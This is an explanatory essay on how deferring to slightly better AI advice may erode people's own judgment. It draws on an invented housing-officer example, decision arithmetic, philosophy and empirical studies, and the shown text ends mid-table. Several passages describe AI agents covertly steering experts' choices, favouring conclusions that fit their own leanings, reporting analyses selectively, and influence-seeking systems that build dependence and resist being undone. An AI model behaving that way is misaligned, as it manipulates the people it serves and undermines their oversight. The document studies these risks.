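# How reliance on slightly better AI advice could erode people's capacity to act for themselves

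## What the concern is

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT for advice as well as for facts. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) gives examples of people consulting chatbots about embarrassing symptoms, mental health and legal questions. It also quotes a user of the companion app Replika, who says, "Often we decide together, from the more trivial to complex problems." The concern is that this kind of help could slowly leave people unable to judge and act without it, even if the help is good and everybody accepts it freely. Researchers on AI risk count this as a way of losing control to machines, though an unusual one because it requires no force or deception.

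### The chain of steps

Written out, the claim is a chain in which each step makes the next more likely:

1. An assistant's advice is a little better than what a person would have come up with alone, or it arrives a little sooner.
2. The person follows it more often.
3. Since the advice has mostly worked out, the person checks less of it.
4. Deciding less and checking less, the person gets less practice.
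5. With less practice, the person becomes worse at judging and acting alone.
6. The advice now beats the person's own judgment by a wider margin, so the person needs it more.

The last step in the chain reinforces the first, because the assistant's advantage grows when a person's own judgment gets worse, even if the assistant does not improve. The chain therefore does not depend on further progress in AI, though progress would presumably speed it up. Checking the assistant's recommendations catches errors and also gives people practice, because they can hardly check a recommendation without redoing some of the reasoning behind it.

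Ruth, an invented example, is a housing officer who looks after two hundred rented flats. In spring she decides on a repayment plan for a tenant who is three months behind with the rent, drafts a letter and asks an AI assistant only to make it less stiff. The new draft is better than hers. By summer she describes the arrears and asks for options before deciding on a plan. The list includes a hardship fund she would have missed, and she still opens the tenant's file to check whether the suggestions fit. By winter she pastes in the file, asks what to do, reads the first few lines of the reply and sends the letter that comes with it. Most of these letters are fine, and her tenants are probably no worse off. One afternoon the service is down when a tenant comes to her desk. Ruth knows the rules as well as she ever did, but she has trouble getting started. She is unsure which facts matter, what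 she is trying to achieve and when she has thought about it enough.

In spring she set the aim and made the decision. In summer the assistant set the options and she chose among them. By winter she had only a veto, which she rarely used, though she had never agreed to hand over her job.

Even asking an AI only for help with wording may weaken a person's capacity to act for themselves. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) treats articulation as a skill. By putting a vague sense that something is off into words, a person turns it into a commitment to share and keep to. An assistant that does the drafting takes over that work. On this view, Ruth had not quite finished deciding on the repayment plan until she had to explain it. Rousse offers no measurements, and a good deal of drafting involves no such decision. But if he is even partly right, the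 erosion can begin well before anyone asks a machine what to do.

### The terms

*Deference* is a single act of adopting or acting on another's judgment in place of one's own. *Reliance* is the share of a person's decisions that follow the advice. If Ruth makes forty decisions in a month and thirty of them follow the assistant's advice, her reliance is 75 percent. High reliance is not in itself a mistake. *Overreliance* is a mistake, because it means following advice where one's own judgment or a check would have done better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI risks, traces overreliance to people trusting AI systems beyond what the systems can do. The chain above can occur without overreliance, because Ruth could be right to defer every time and still lose practice at deciding for herself.

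*Agency* is the ability to form one's own aims, decide on them and carry them out. Krook prefers the related term *autonomy*, the capacity to determine the course of one's own life from one's own motives and without external control. *Independent capacity* is what a person can judge and do once the advice is gone, including starting and persisting unprompted. Nobody can judge it from the finished work. Ruth's letters are better in winter than in spring, but her employer can't tell from them what she could write, or decide, on the afternoon of the outage.

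*Disempowerment* is a lasting fall in people's ability to steer their own lives or their society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) counts it as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. People could be in that position and still be numerous and prosperous. Handing over decisions does not meet the test, because people delegate all the time while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. By this standard Ruth is nowhere near disempowered, since her employer can take the assistant away tomorrow.

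### What sets it apart from other ways of losing control

Grey and Segerie sort AI risks into three groups by cause. In misuse, people use AI to do harm. In misalignment, a system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. In systemic risk, harm emerges from the way AI fits into society, without any one party intending it. They class the gradual loss of human capability as a systemic risk, so it does not include coercion, hostile deception or a sudden seizure of power.

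Krook compares life under a wise and benevolent AI to a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a judge hands a person's decisions to a guardian, and he dwells on the singer Britney Spears, who lived under one from 2008 to 2021. The comparison fits the result he fears, a life that someone else manages in one's supposed interest, but it reintroduces coercion as the way people get there. A court imposed the conservatorship on Spears, and she asked a judge to end it. Ruth requested all the help she got, so she has no order to appeal. Krook also assumes an AI vastly more intelligent than any human, at which point deciding for oneself becomes, in his word, "illogical". The chain above assumes a much smaller advantage, which is easier to believe but also leaves people with more reason to keep deciding the things they care about.

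Dependence on honest AI advice is harder to separate from deception by a hostile AI in practice than in theory. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), described how training might produce systems that seek influence. He suggested that such systems would make themselves useful early on, for instance by giving reasonable-looking policy advice so that people consult them more widely. To Ruth, an honest assistant and a system of that kind would look the same, though their advice would be good for different reasons. A hostile system or a new owner could also later exploit dependence that grew from honest advice. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, lists human enfeeblement among the social conditions that make other disasters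 more likely, since people and institutions with impaired judgment might mismanage dangerous technologies.

People can also lose influence over outcomes while keeping all their abilities. ARCHES describes an economy of autonomous corporations that mine, manufacture and trade among themselves until they no longer need human customers or workers. The humans in that scenario may be as clever and energetic as ever, but they have nothing left to bargain with. Ruth's case is the reverse. Her signature still determines what happens to each tenant, so she has kept her influence, but she has become less able to use it without help.

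Catalogues of AI risk tend to merge these two losses. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that pools many earlier classifications, has a single category for "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers feeling disempowered, losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life and becoming "cognitively enfeebled". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 experts, uses the same category. One expert in that study gave an example that combines both losses, in which people hand more and more decisions to tools from the two leading AI companies, their critical thinking degrades, and the owners of the tools gain influence. That may well be how it would happen, but the two losses need different remedies. Practice could restore Ruth's judgment, but it wouldn't help people who lack bargaining power. Votes or shares in the machine economy would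 give those people leverage, but wouldn't improve anyone's thinking.

### Where the idea comes from

The worry is much older than computers. In 1840 the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America*, tried to describe a kind of oppression he could not name. He expected the rulers of democratic peoples to be guardians rather than tyrants. The government would look after people's security, pleasures and main concerns, and in doing so it would make the exercise of free agency "less useful and less frequent". Tocqueville thought that nations see anarchy coming and prepare for it, but that they move toward servitude more slowly and without noticing.

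Tocqueville thought that being controlled in minor affairs every day wears down people's habit of using their own will, so that they choose badly on the rare occasions when a large choice is still theirs, such as an election. This is nearly the opposite of a natural defence of taking advice, which is that it clears away trivia and leaves people free to think about what matters. Whether judgment in large matters depends on practice in small ones is an empirical question, and Tocqueville had only political observation to go on. He was also describing a state whose laws "constantly restrained" people from acting, whereas anyone may ignore an AI assistant.

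In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined people living alone in underground cells, where a universal Machine supplies everything. Each person owns a Book that lists the button to press for any need, such as being cold, having indigestion or being "at a loss for a word". Over the years everyone learns a narrower duty, until nobody understands the Machine as a whole. Then it begins to fail. People complain bitterly about faults in the music and stinking bathwater, but they get used to them and forget. When the repair apparatus itself needs repair, they wait patiently for it to recover, and when everything stops they die in the tunnels.

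Forster adds something that Tocqueville lacks, which is that dependence can outlast the advantage that produced it. By the end the Machine serves people worse than their ancestors served themselves, and it is still better than anything they can now manage. This is the widening gap of the chain above, with the service getting worse as well. The story contains some coercion too, since dissenters risk expulsion to the surface and death, and being fiction it can only show that the sequence hangs together. (Scott Alexander's later fable "The Whispering Earring" drops both the threats and the breakdown and keeps only advice that is never wrong.)

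The part of Christiano's 2019 essay about slow failure applied the worry to machine learning. Trial and error on large amounts of data, he wrote, can find whatever gets Bob to vote for Alice. It cannot in the same way help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her, because success at that is hard to measure. As more of society runs on goals that are easy to measure, human reasoning counts for less. There may be no moment at which people agree that things have gone wrong, and many of them will be getting richer. Bob can lose influence without becoming less capable, because the reasoning used against him improves, and in Christiano's account this ends in systematic manipulation. The essay is therefore mainly about lost influence, but like Ruth's story it describes a slow change without a clear warning.

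The AI risk literature calls this concern "enfeeblement". Rousse credits the term to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose 2019 book *Human Compatible* warned that people could lose the know-how to maintain their own civilization and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Later writers used the word in different senses. ARCHES applies it to people who grow physically or mentally weaker through assistance or interference from AI, and proposes tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy and working memory to detect a decline. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) lists "loss of autonomy and enfeeblement" as a hazard alongside weaponized AI and deceptive systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says enfeeblement would happen because people have little reason to learn anything once AIs do the work. Rousse thinks the deeper loss would be the capacity to care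 about things at all.

Grey and Segerie come closest to describing the chain. They describe many small delegations, each sensible on its own, that together erode people's skill, confidence and ability to notice when a recommendation is wrong. They support this mostly by argument, and by analogy with satellite navigation, which they say has weakened spatial reasoning. Even if that is right, it concerns one skill and does not show that losing it makes people rely on advice in the rest of their lives.

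### What the evidence has to show

Each step in this chain needs evidence, including that a small edge in quality or speed makes people defer more, and that deferring more makes them check less. Tests of independent capacity must be done without the advice, because performance with the assistant reflects the person and the assistant together.

Even if every step is real, the steps may not reinforce one another enough to keep reliance growing. Suppose, for illustration, that ten extra points of reliance weaken a person's judgment enough to add another five, which then add two and a half, and so on. The total rise levels off at twenty points. If each round instead adds as much as the one before, reliance climbs until the person follows all the advice. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can test a single step, but it can hardly tell these two outcomes apart; that requires studying the same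 people over months.

Ruth might get her old judgment back after a few awkward weeks of working through the files herself, if she wants to and her employer gives her the time. A society could find it much harder to recover. Grey and Segerie fear that the skills and institutions needed to work without AI might be gone by the time anyone wanted them. Christiano, interviewed on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, gave a different reason for the same fear: once people have delegated most of the world's work to AI systems, they have no other way of getting it done, and the systems could block any attempt to undo the change.

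## Why following slightly better advice looks reasonable each time

A small advantage is enough to make relying on an adviser look reasonable. If the adviser is right slightly more often than a person, and the person knows nothing else relevant to the question, the person gets the most answers right by following the adviser every time they disagree, rather than only most of the time.

### A two-point advantage

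Suppose Ruth has to predict whether tenants will keep to a repayment plan. About half of them do, and wrongly predicting yes is as bad as wrongly predicting no. Ruth is right 70 percent of the time and her AI assistant 72 percent. Their errors are independent, so Ruth is just as likely to be wrong about a tenant whether the assistant is right or wrong.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives each answer a weight that depends on how reliable its source is. For a source that is right with probability *p*, the weight is the logarithm of the odds:

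weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Ruth's weight is 0.85 and the assistant's is 0.94. The rule for combining opinions is to add up the weights behind each answer and pick the answer with the larger total. With two opinions, the one with the larger weight wins every disagreement, however small the margin. When Ruth disagrees, the chance that the assistant is right falls from 72 to 52 percent, which is still more than half.

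Over 1,000 tenants, the expected results are:

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth right** | 504 | 196 |
| **Ruth wrong** | 216 | 84 |

They disagree about 412 tenants. If Ruth defers on all of them, she corrects 216 wrong answers but gives up 196 right ones, and ends up with 720 correct predictions instead of 700. That is one more for every fifty tenants. She would remember plenty of cases in which she had been right and the assistant wrong, but deferring would still be the better policy. Settling each disagreement with a coin toss would also be worse than deferring, since she could expect only 710 correct predictions.

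Under this policy, Ruth's own opinion never changes the answer. If she needs ten minutes to form an opinion about each tenant, she spends about 167 hours on 1,000 tenants and gets no more predictions right than if she had copied the assistant's. The argument for following the advice is therefore also an argument for not thinking about the question first. Her opinion is still useful for one thing, judging how much confidence the answer deserves. When she and the assistant agree, they are right 86 percent of the time. Knowing which cases are doubtful helps if she can do something about them, such as phoning the tenant.

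Small leads like this do occur. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) reported a test of legal research in which lawyers with digital search tools scored 69 percent and ChatGPT scored 74 percent. Those scores are grades for written reports, so the arithmetic doesn't apply to them exactly. Newer systems may well have a larger lead.

### When the person's own judgment still counts

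The result above assumes that Ruth is equally reliable on every file and knows nothing that the assistant doesn't. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that a person and a machine complement each other only if there is a specific source of advantage, such as different information, different objectives or a different model of the world.

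It can make a large difference if a person's confidence varies from case to case. Suppose Ruth's 70 percent is an average over two kinds of file. Half are tenants she knows well, where she is right 90 percent of the time, and half are strangers, where she is guessing and is right 50 percent of the time. The assistant is right 72 percent of the time on both. Ruth should keep her own answer on the tenants she knows and follow the assistant on the strangers, which makes her right 81 percent of the time. But she has to know which files are which. If she trusted herself on the strangers and the assistant on the tenants she knows, she would be right only 61 percent of the time, which is worse than ignoring the assistant altogether.

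Some evidence suggests that this kind of self-knowledge matters in practice. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) paired people with image-recognition models and measured how well each one's confidence tracked whether it was right. Combining them produced a gain of 2.1 percent in pairs where the person and the model were similar in this respect, and 5.8 percent where they differed most. But a better assistant would shrink Ruth's role. If it were right 95 percent of the time on every file, she should follow it even on the tenants she knows well.

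Private information gives Ruth a similar advantage. A tenant may have told her that he starts a job in May, which isn't in the file. The assistant could take the job into account if somebody noticed that it mattered and Ruth typed it in, so her advantage lasts only for things she hasn't passed on or can't easily put into words.

Ruth also knows what she is trying to achieve. If a tenant will probably break a plan, whether she should still offer one depends on how much risk of unpaid rent she will accept to avoid an eviction. The assistant's 72 percent measures only how accurately it predicts repayment.

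Even when the assistant's judgment outweighs Ruth's, hers is still useful when combined with other people's. Suppose a colleague who is also right 70 percent of the time reads the file separately and agrees with Ruth rather than the assistant. Their combined weight is 1.69 against the assistant's 0.94, and they are right in about two thirds of such cases. If both had stopped forming opinions because the assistant was better than either of them, nobody would have known that it was probably wrong.

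Correlated errors don't change how much Ruth gains by deferring. If she and the assistant tend to fail on the same tenants, so that both are wrong about 200 of them instead of 84, they disagree about only 180. The assistant is right about 100 of those and Ruth about 80, so she still gets 20 more right by deferring. Their agreement is less reassuring, though, because they are right only 76 percent of the time when they agree. Ruth has a reason to override the assistant only if she can recognise a pattern in its errors, for instance that it keeps applying a benefit rule that has changed.

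In real life, nobody would tell Ruth the two percentages. She would need to compare about 4,100 predictions with what the tenants did before she could distinguish a two-point lead from chance (at two standard errors), and she looks after only two hundred flats. Over any hundred predictions, she would outscore the assistant about a third of the time. Theoretical work often leaves this problem out. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a 2022 model of human-AI teams by Mark Steyvers and colleagues treats the reliabilities as known. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify overriding the assistant, because the decision on a single file depends only on Ruth's best estimate of the assistant's accuracy. But it does give her a reason to keep making some predictions independently, since otherwise she would have none of her own to compare with the assistant's.

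### Does an authority's judgment replace one's own?

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, considered much the same question before AI advice was common. He asked what happens if someone recognises an authority as more reliable but still makes up their own mind first, then gives the authority's answer some extra weight. They make mistakes at the authority's rate when the extra weight is enough to change their mind, and at their own, higher rate when it isn't. They match the authority's record only if they let its judgment "pre-empt" their own. Raz limits this argument to cases where there is "no other relevant information available", and the coin-tossing version of Ruth shows that it works in such a case.

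Linda Zagzebski extended this from political authority to belief. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), she holds that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces the reasons they already had on the question, instead of being weighed alongside them. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it knows she is late but doesn't weigh that against the law. For Zagzebski, a person may treat someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that beliefs formed that way will survive their own reflection better than beliefs they work out alone. She applies the idea even to instruments such as thermometers and GPS systems, so applying it to an AI assistant would be consistent with her view.

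Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that experts are advisers whose word is one more piece of evidence, though sometimes a very strong one. She discusses an experiment that Zagzebski uses, in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time. People tend to choose green only 75 percent of the time, which works out to being right about 62 percent of the time. Zagzebski takes this to favour pre-emption. Lackey answers that people would do as well as the rats if they kept their own reasons but gave the better source enough weight to override them every time. She adds that they would do better still if they followed an authority except when they knew it was wrong.

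Lackey's other main objection concerns absurd advice. Zagzebski considers a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, and replies that the patient trusts the doctor less than she trusts her own belief that this is too many. Lackey thinks this reply concedes the objection, because the patient can recognise the prescription as absurd only by weighing it against what she already knows. This seems right, since a person who had set all their own reasons aside could not tell when to start using them again. Augusto Kern Hexsel defends a narrower version of pre-emption, which allows people to disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases, but they would still need some knowledge of their own to recognise those cases.

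The two views lead to the same answers for Ruth's simple predictions, but they differ in what they mean for her own thinking. She has no need to form a judgment if the assistant's replaces hers. If the assistant's judgment is evidence, she needs something to weigh it against, and she can combine her view with her colleague's and explain the result. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer because a competent colleague said so, though she hasn't seen the test results herself. The diagnosis is correct, but she can't answer the patient's questions about it. Ruth would be in the same position if she had simply adopted the assistant's judgment and a tenant asked why she had turned him down.

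Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the dispute to AI and sides with the evidence view. He thinks pre-emption is riskier with AI systems than with human experts, because AI systems rarely show hesitation and often give no reasons that a user could examine. Under his rule, a user should withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
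- There are signs of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the user defers. Lange expects this to protect expertise, because people have to stay active enough to notice the exceptions. He offers no data for that, and the rule seems to offer less protection than he suggests. On an ordinary file where none of the four situations seems to arise, Ruth defers just as she would under pre-emption. Noticing when one has arisen takes the kind of judgment she may be losing. Lange also thinks that few current AI systems meet his standard for an authority, but a person who sees good answers every day may defer to a system that doesn't meet it.

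The track-record argument needs only accuracy, so it applies even if machines can't be experts. A thermometer isn't an expert on fevers, but most people are still right to trust it over their own hand. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that machines can be experts, and rejects the idea that people have an obligation to rely on a system just because its predictions are accurate.

### How people and AI systems perform together

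In practice people do not always follow the better source, which raises the question of whether their own judgment adds anything. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard meta-analysis, though it is now mostly of historical interest because its 106 experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is the difference between two average scores in units of their typical spread). But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

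The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than leaving the task to the AI (*g* = −0.54). When the person was better, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). In one experiment, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. For classifying images of birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. These figures are consistent with that hypothesis. If the errors were independent, at least one of the two had the right answer on about 88 percent of the reviews and 95 percent of the birds. People working with the AI came close to that limit on the birds but fell far short of it on the reviews.

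This partly supports Raz. On the hotel reviews, people were four points less accurate than if they had deferred completely, but still far more accurate than they would have been alone. On the birds, deferring completely would have lowered their accuracy by 17 points. The overall loss is also less settled than the headline figure suggests, because the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes.

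Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) looked again at the same studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that most gave people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out the correct answer after each case. When the AI explained its answers but participants didn't get this feedback, human–AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but the uncertainty range included zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern.

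Later studies of chatbots have mostly had similar results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 percent for doctors without it and 92 percent for the model alone. The doctors had access to much better advice and gained almost nothing from it, which suggests that people don't automatically follow better advice. But a hospital manager who saw those figures would have a reason to tell doctors to follow the model's advice.

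How people and AI divide the work seems to matter too. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, tested a chatbot that combined its own diagnosis with the clinician's and commented on where they differed. Clinicians scored 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when it went second, against 75 percent with their usual resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent. The difference between the pairs and the AI alone was not statistically significant, but with so few clinicians the trial could easily have missed a real one. Working with the AI clearly helped the clinicians, but there is no sign that the pairs did better than the AI alone.

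There are exceptions, such as *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), in which people who managed stock with help from a language model did about 10 percent better than the stronger of the two, person or model, did alone. By contrast, Kahn reports an advertising study in which ads made entirely by AI drew 19 percent more clicks, while ads that people made and AI then edited did worse than ads people made by themselves.

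The largest recent synthesis is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Much as in 2024, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could test the second result. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, with only small human checks, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Still, two largely separate bodies of research now suggest that when an AI is better at a decision, a person who reviews its answer and makes the final decision usually doesn't improve it.

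### The effect on later decisions

All of these comparisons treat a person's ability as fixed. In the worked example, Ruth's own predictions are right 70 percent of the time, whether she has just made a thousand herself or copied a thousand from the assistant.

Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that after two years of copying she would be right only 60 percent of the time alone. While the assistant is running she still gets 72 percent right, so the decline doesn't show in her results. When she has to judge a tenant without it, her accuracy is ten points lower than it used to be. If she has to do this for more than one tenant in six, she gets fewer predictions right overall than if she had never used the assistant. The assistant's lead over her has also grown from two points to twelve, as the chain implies, so following it now gains 120 correct predictions per thousand instead of 20.

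Ruth could avoid this by making her own prediction before looking at the assistant's. She would still get 720 right and would stay in practice. But her own prediction takes an extra ten minutes and gains her nothing on any one file, so if she decides file by file, she will skip it every time.

If the assistant were always available and never got worse, and Ruth had no other use for her own judgment, she could lose it without getting any more predictions wrong. Otherwise, she might suddenly need it again. According to Lackey, people who come to reject an authority they have relied on have missed years of opportunities to gather evidence, hear opposing views and draw their own conclusions, and they have little to fall back on.

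Experiments on human-AI pairs were not designed to measure how much ability people lose by relying on AI. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. In the typical study that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, participants worked through about thirty cases in a single session, which is hardly long enough for skills to decline.

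## How AI suggestions shift judgments that have no right answer

Ruth has to decide how much unpaid rent to risk to spare a family an eviction. Unlike her predictions about repayment, this decision has no right answer, and two experienced housing officers could disagree about it for years without either being mistaken. The argument for deferring to an assistant because of its track record therefore doesn't apply. People still take suggestions on such questions, and if the suggestions lean towards one side, that is hard to spot afterwards because it causes no errors to count.

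### Analysts and an agent with a hidden lean

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this directly in a trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published in October 2026. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what. Fifty worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8, and the other eleven chose to work without an AI agent. The analysts had to judge whether an advice programme for farms in a fictional cooperative was working, and recommend expanding or ending it.

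The analysts had to make four decisions about method, each with two reasonable options. One, given as an example in The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, was whether to measure productivity as harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. The others were how to compare the farms, how to weight the data, and whether to assess all the farms in the cooperative or only those enrolled in the programme. For each decision, the researchers picked one option at random and instructed the agent to favour it. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it. The analysts did not know about these instructions.

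They chose the agent's option in 86 percent of the decisions, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the agent had made no difference. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that agreement was high on all four decisions: 92 percent for the productivity measure, 90 for the weighting, 82 for the method of comparison and 81 for which farms to include.

The 86 percent agreement rate overstates how often the agent determined the choice, because an analyst who ignored it would still have agreed with it half the time. If the agent determined 72 percent of the decisions and the analysts made the other 28 percent without regard to it, they would agree with it 86 percent of the time (72 plus half of 28). Even 72 percent is a great deal of influence over specialists working in their own field.

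Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched 60 percent of the time when it argued for the other option and 6 percent of the time when it agreed with them. Whether the agent agreed was random, so its arguments probably caused the difference. Averaged over both situations, these analysts ended up choosing the agent's option about 77 percent of the time. The rate among those who hadn't stated a preference was therefore presumably above 86 percent. Forming a view first may offer some protection, but people who state a preference early may simply be surer of their views.

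The analysts mostly didn't mention the agent when they explained their choices. In at least one answer, 77 percent of them used arguments the agent had made earlier, sometimes in nearly the same words, but only 15 percent said the arguments came from the AI. At the end, 52 percent of those who answered a questionnaire thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these people about as much as those who said it had the leading role. Analysts who followed the agent closely were also about as confident in their conclusions as the others, so an employer could not have found out by asking them who had been swayed.

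If the random draw had favoured the other option, many of the same analysts would apparently have found the opposite argument convincing. They did respond to reasons, but the agent's lean determined which reasons they heard. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian news article, points out that both options were defensible each time, and that following a convincing and sound argument does not in itself mean giving up one's intellectual independence. A person who adopts a colleague's good argument has also changed her mind for a reason. According to Obozrevatel, the researchers explain the shift by saying that experts often start without a position and form one as they work. If an agent makes a strong case for one option at that stage, they may adopt its assumptions without giving the alternative enough attention.

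The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it leaned toward expanding the programme, 54 percent of the analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 percent when it leaned the other way. TecnoAndroid reports that the effect on the overall recommendation, which also allowed for prolonging the programme, had a *p*-value of 0.037 without adjustments and 0.069 in the main model, which adjusted for the participants' characteristics. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the agent had no effect, and the usual threshold is 0.05. Both tests were one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the expected direction, and a two-tailed test would roughly double both values. The trial had fifty participants, and it gives strong evidence that the agent influenced their methods but only weak evidence that it influenced their conclusions.

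This may be because the analysts could by then compare their numerical results with a fixed threshold for the programme, a productivity gain of 3 to 4 percent. The agent's earlier suggestions could still affect the recommendation by changing those results. If Ruth's employer told her to offer a plan to anyone who owes less than four months' rent, her assistant would have little room to sway her on most files, though it could still affect what she counts as rent owed.

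The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's leans to measure the effect, and they warn that the influence may be weaker in ordinary work. They tested only one task, one profession and one model. A persuasive human colleague might have moved the analysts just as much.

The comparison with the eleven participants who worked without an agent is much less reliable than the study's other results. The fifty who used the agent took a median of 65 minutes and three of them made serious errors of method, while the eleven took 90 minutes and six made such errors. But the eleven had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the AI. The 86 percent figure doesn't depend on this comparison, because the researchers assigned the leans at random among the fifty.

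### Leans that nobody assigned

In ordinary use nobody instructs an assistant to prefer harvest per hectare, but there is some evidence that assistants aren't neutral even without such instructions. That evidence makes *Who's Aligned to Whom?* more important. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) first measured what AI agents believed about several topics. It then gave unaltered agents identical numerical data with different descriptions of what the data were about, and let them draw their own conclusions. In all three domains, the agents reached a positive conclusion most often when the description fitted the model's existing beliefs, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it contradicted those beliefs. Their numerical estimates followed the same pattern.

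Using prior beliefs can be reasonable. A statistician should be more suspicious of a surprising result about a well-understood drug than of the same numbers about an unknown one. But an agent's beliefs seldom appear in the record of a decision, which makes the analysis harder for the person receiving it to judge. Ruth probably knows whether a colleague generally sides with tenants, and she can ask him, but she may have no idea what her assistant's leanings are or whether they change when she rewords the question.

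An agent also makes many choices without showing them to anyone. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents personas with different assigned beliefs and had them analyse data in cases where many approaches were defensible. Agents with different personas explored different approaches and tended to select final analyses that suited their assigned beliefs. Agents can try many analyses quickly and cheaply, which makes selective reporting easier to do and harder to detect.

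The analysts at least faced each decision and heard an argument about it, whereas someone who receives only a finished analysis does neither. If Ruth asks her assistant for options and it leaves out a temporary rent reduction, she never considers one, so the assistant can influence her decision without persuading her of anything. This kind of influence grows as a person hands over more work, and a study that measures how people respond to arguments would miss it.

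### Suggestions that arrive while someone is writing

Autocomplete can change people's opinions without presenting a case. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest sentence continuations favouring one side. This group was more likely to take that side in their posts, and their own opinions, surveyed later, leaned the same way. The assistant used GPT-3, which is long out of date, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

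Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this with two larger experiments on social and political issues. Participants' attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position, and most of them didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. Similar suggestions had less influence when people just read them as fixed text. Exposure to the arguments therefore can't fully explain the shift, and receiving them while writing seems to matter.

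Rousse's view that people partly make up their minds by putting a thought into words would explain this. The experiments didn't test that idea, and there are simpler possible explanations, such as people wanting their survey answers to match what they have just written. But the result makes even Ruth's first request, to make a letter less stiff, look a little less innocent, because a softer letter about arrears also expresses a slightly different view of them.

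### Where AI's persuasive advantage comes from

In Anthropic's trial, the agent argued openly, but for only one side of each question. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who were trying equally hard to persuade. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

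In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. The persuaders' effects below are relative to a chat about a neutral topic:

| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift (points) |
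|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to persuade by giving information | 13 to 14 |

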